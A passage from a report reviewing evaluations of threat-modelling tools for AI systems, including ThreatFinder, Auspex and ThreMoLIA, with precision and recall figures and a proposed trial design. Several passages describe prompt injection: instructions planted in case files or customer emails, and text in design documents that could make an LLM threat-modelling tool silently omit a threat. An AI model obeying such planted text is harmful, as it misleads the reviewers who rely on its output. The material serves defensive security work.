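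Only one team used each method, and the eSTRIDE team had an extra member, so the difference could come from the people rather than the method. *Finding security threats that matter*, a later paper by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues with almost the same title, covers two industrial cases and again reports twice as many high-priority threats with eSTRIDE. This result gives some support to the retailer's ranking of threat patterns by worst loss.

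### Perfect recall from very long lists

ThreatFinder is a threat-modelling tool for AI systems that works without a language model. Users mark the AI assets on a diagram, such as datasets and models, and the tool looks up threats to those kinds of asset in a database. Sharif tested it for a 2023 bachelor's thesis at the University of Zurich, *Design and Implementation of a Threat Modeling Approach for AI-based Systems*. The test system was a platform for training models on medical data, and experts had identified 44 threats to it. Seven participants, most with computing degrees but including a pharmacist and a lawyer, then used the tool on the same platform.

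Four of the seven found all 44 threats, but their lists were extremely long. In the precision figures below, only the experts' threats count as correct, and the last column is based on an assumed review time of one minute per entry.

| Participant's background | Entries listed | Precision | Time to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data science | 1,668 | 2.6% | 28 hours |
| Data science | 901 | 4.9% | 15 hours |
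| Software systems | 296 | 14.9% | 5 hours |
| Pharmacy | 1,232 | 3.6% | 21 hours |

The perfect recall is less impressive than it looks because ThreatFinder's database of 96 distinct threats included all 44 on the experts' list. The tool selected threats by broad category of asset, so participants who used every category and didn't filter out too much were certain to find all the experts' threats. Many entries in the participants' lists must also have been repeats, so merging them would shorten the lists considerably.

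The published version of the research, *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024), reports the four successes but not the length of the lists. It adds a case study of a law firm that wanted a hosted language model to draft objection letters. The users in this case filtered more strictly, choosing the confidentiality of customer data as their main concern and excluding threats from model development. That left three threats: leaks through the prompt, leaks through the output, and theft from the existing customer database.

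Anyone could review three threats in a few minutes, but the filters may have removed something important. The model would read case files from an outside service, and none of the three threats involves instructions planted in those files. A condition that checks the inventory record, like those in the retailer's pattern library, would have kept this threat if the model could send text outside the firm. The case study has no expert list for comparison, so it can't show how much the firm missed.

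### Auspex and its chained prompts

Crossman, Plummer and colleagues (2025), in *Auspex*, describe a tool that JP Morgan Chase built to write threat models with a language model. Its prompts contain the working methods of the bank's own threat modellers, such as how they break a system into parts and which controls they expect to find. The bank hasn't published the full prompts, but the paper explains the sequence:

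1. The user uploads an architecture diagram, and the model describes its components, data flows, entry points and security boundaries.
2. Further prompts reduce this to a summary, a list of key features and a list of components to analyse. Each prompt includes the results of the previous ones.
3. The user chooses a role for the model, such as cloud security analyst. The prompt for that role produces a list of threats.
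4. Separate prompts label each threat by STRIDE category and by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability.

The user can correct the text at each step. Otherwise, an error in the first description, such as a missing trust boundary, would carry through to the threats.

For the evaluation, Auspex used GPT-4-Turbo to analyse eight of the bank's real systems. Eight experts each judged the results for a system they had already modelled by hand. They called 85 of the 246 threats false positives, which implies a precision of 65%. They mostly agreed that the tool improved their work.

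The evaluation didn't measure recall, because the experts' own threat models were too inconsistent to serve as a reference. The experts also judged whether a threat was realistic, not whether it was new to them. A list of 30 threats that an expert already knows may save time writing them down, but it doesn't make the system safer. The experts were volunteers from the company that built the tool, so they may have judged its output more generously.

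### Generated threats compared with known ones

*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) tested six tools on two applications that use biometric login, and compared 56 generated threat models with lists by novices and experts. The generated threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall and were worst at finding the threats that experts had listed. The wording of the prompts affected performance about as much as the choice of model. Software matched the threats by comparing the meaning of sentences, so it may have missed some matches where a tool and an expert described the same threat very differently.

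In *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs*, Zelenskiy and Sadovykh (2025) gave 24 system descriptions, with 745 known threats in total, to OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet. The models found plausible threats, including some not among the 745, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of expert threat models. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested eight models on a narrower task, sorting threats to 5G mobile networks into STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently enough to rely on.

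Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant results for the support assistant in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. They tested their own tool, ThreMoLIA, with GPT-5 on two deliberately insecure applications. One was a banking application with 63 known flaws, ten of them in its AI customer support. They compared ThreMoLIA with Microsoft's threat modelling tool, which applies STRIDE to a diagram.

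| Tool and input | Known flaws found in the bank |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool, diagram | 35 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, diagram | 46 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, diagram and some documentation | 54 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, diagram and more documentation | 52 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, both sets of results with documentation combined | 58 of 63 |

Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in the AI support assistant, while ThreMoLIA's best configurations found all ten. A company that relies on an older threat library could therefore get a reasonable list of threats to its website but nothing useful about its assistant. Adding some documentation helped, but the larger set produced slightly worse results than the smaller one.

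Adamov and colleagues didn't measure precision. They treated any generated threat that fitted a framework such as STRIDE as valid, even if it matched no known flaw, so a very long list would not have lowered ThreMoLIA's score. GPT-5's training data may also have included the two applications, although the researchers renamed them to reduce this risk.

A threat model entry can be correct but useless. In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues show typical failures in threats generated for a facial recognition system. ChatGPT warned of "brute force attacks", which is standard security advice barely adapted to the system. STRIDE-GPT, an open-source tool, listed the logging of login attempts as a threat, although logging is a control. They argue that a useful entry identifies the design flaw, suggests a fix, explains why the threat matters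 and fits the particular system. For the support assistant, "An attacker could inject a prompt" does not meet these criteria. A useful entry would be "A customer's email can make the order lookup return someone else's address, because the lookup account can read every order", together with a suggested fix.

All of these evaluations predate the stronger models now available. The newest model named in any of them is GPT-5. The poor results from 2025 therefore probably understate what a good tool can do now, especially at finding expert-level threats. But stronger models may not produce shorter or more relevant lists, and we can't tell from these evaluations whether they do.

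Ranking the tools by their published scores would also be a mistake, because the scores measure different things. Auspex's 65% is precision as judged by colleagues, while ThreMoLIA's 58 out of 63 is recall on a public test application. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, found a similar problem in intrusion detection, where careful studies disagreed about which algorithm was best, most likely because they had tested the algorithms differently.

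### Time saved, time added

Crossman and colleagues say that Auspex produces a threat model in minutes, compared with weeks or months by hand, but the minutes cover only generating a draft, while the weeks or months cover the whole process. An average Auspex list had 31 threats. At five minutes per threat, an expert would need more than two and a half hours to review the list, including nearly an hour on false positives. That time is well spent if the alternative is a month's wait, but hard to justify if a developer could have found the worst three threats in half an hour with the retailer's patterns.

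Without a packaged or automated threat model, a team may get no review at all. Shostack defends fast and cheap methods on the grounds that the industry often does nothing instead. For the many teams that no security engineer has time to help, a list that finds half of the serious threats would be an improvement, as long as nobody treats it as complete.

A generated list of threats may discourage people from thinking for themselves. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), a plan for an experiment on how people check threats, predicts that participants who don't fully trust the language model's first advice may do better. A team can reduce this risk by writing down the threats it considers worst before opening the generated list.

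A threat modelling tool that uses a language model also belongs in the AI inventory. ThreMoLIA, for example, draws on design documents and earlier threat models. At the retailer, these documents might include a supplier's integration guide or a bug report that quotes a customer's email. Text planted in either could make the tool leave out a threat, and a reviewer reading 30 plausible entries would be unlikely to notice the omission. If the tool stored the incomplete threat model for later reviews, the same threat could be left out of the threat models for other systems.

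The tool also handles detailed descriptions of the company's weaknesses, so the retailer should let it send data only to the approved model supplier and should not let it close findings or approve releases. Tools without a language model avoid some of these problems. Von der Assen and colleagues designed their version of ThreatFinder to analyse the diagram in the user's browser, so the diagram never leaves the computer.

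### Threats listed and incidents avoided

Most of this research counts threats on a list, and some measures only whether people like a method. *Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability* (2025), for instance, used a questionnaire to show that people with little technical background found two graphical methods acceptable. Acceptance matters because engineers won't keep using a method they dislike, but a method they like can still miss the worst threat.

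Few studies follow what happens after threat modelling. One exception is a 2018 case study by Stevens and colleagues, in which 25 practitioners at an enterprise learned a threat modelling method. According to Tuma and colleagues, the researchers followed up after 30 and 120 days. Without a comparison group, such a study can't show what would have happened if nobody had learned the method.

Serious incidents are too rare for most companies to judge threat modelling by counting them. Suppose 5% of AI systems have a serious incident each year, and threat modelling halves that rate. A trial would need about 900 systems with threat modelling and 900 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. A company can more realistically measure whether teams find known flaws and then remove real ones.

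### A trial across a company's teams

A company with 24 teams that build AI products could test patterns and generated lists together by randomly assigning six teams to each of four conditions: usual practice, one-page patterns, a generated list, or both. All 24 teams would contribute to both comparisons, because 12 would have patterns and 12 wouldn't, and the same split would apply to generated lists. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* also randomly assigns people to four groups, and its pilot with 41 students shows that this design is workable.

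Each team would first analyse two test systems in which the security team has planted flaws and ranked them by severity. Teams with a generated list would see it only after writing their own, so the company could tell what the tool had added. Each team would then review its own product in the same way.

| Measure | How the company collects it |
|---|---|
| Recall | Share of planted flaws found, with severe flaws reported separately |
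| Precision | Assessors who don't know a team's condition judge every entry, and count vague ones as wrong |
| Time | Minutes spent by the team and by reviewers, including time spent dismissing wrong entries |
| Design changes | Changes to code or permissions in the team's own product after 30 and 120 days, checked in the repository |
| Remaining flaws | Testers who don't know the condition attack each product for two days after six months |

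Even a trial with 24 teams can detect only large effects. If the standard deviation of recall between teams is 20 percentage points, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 24 points. To detect half that difference, the company would need four times as many teams, which it could perhaps find by sharing the test systems with other companies.

Le advises researchers to match a study's design to the decision it should inform, and to state whom the results apply to and when they would not hold. The company should therefore decide before the trial how much extra recall would justify an extra hour of review. It should also record which version of the model generated the lists. When the supplier releases a new version, the security team can run it on the same test systems without taking up the developers' time.

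The retailer has too few AI systems for such a trial, but it can still use planted flaws. It could make a test copy of the support assistant, restore the order lookup's access to every customer's orders and remove the monthly cap on refunds. A developer who hasn't worked on the assistant would then have half an hour to find both flaws using the patterns.
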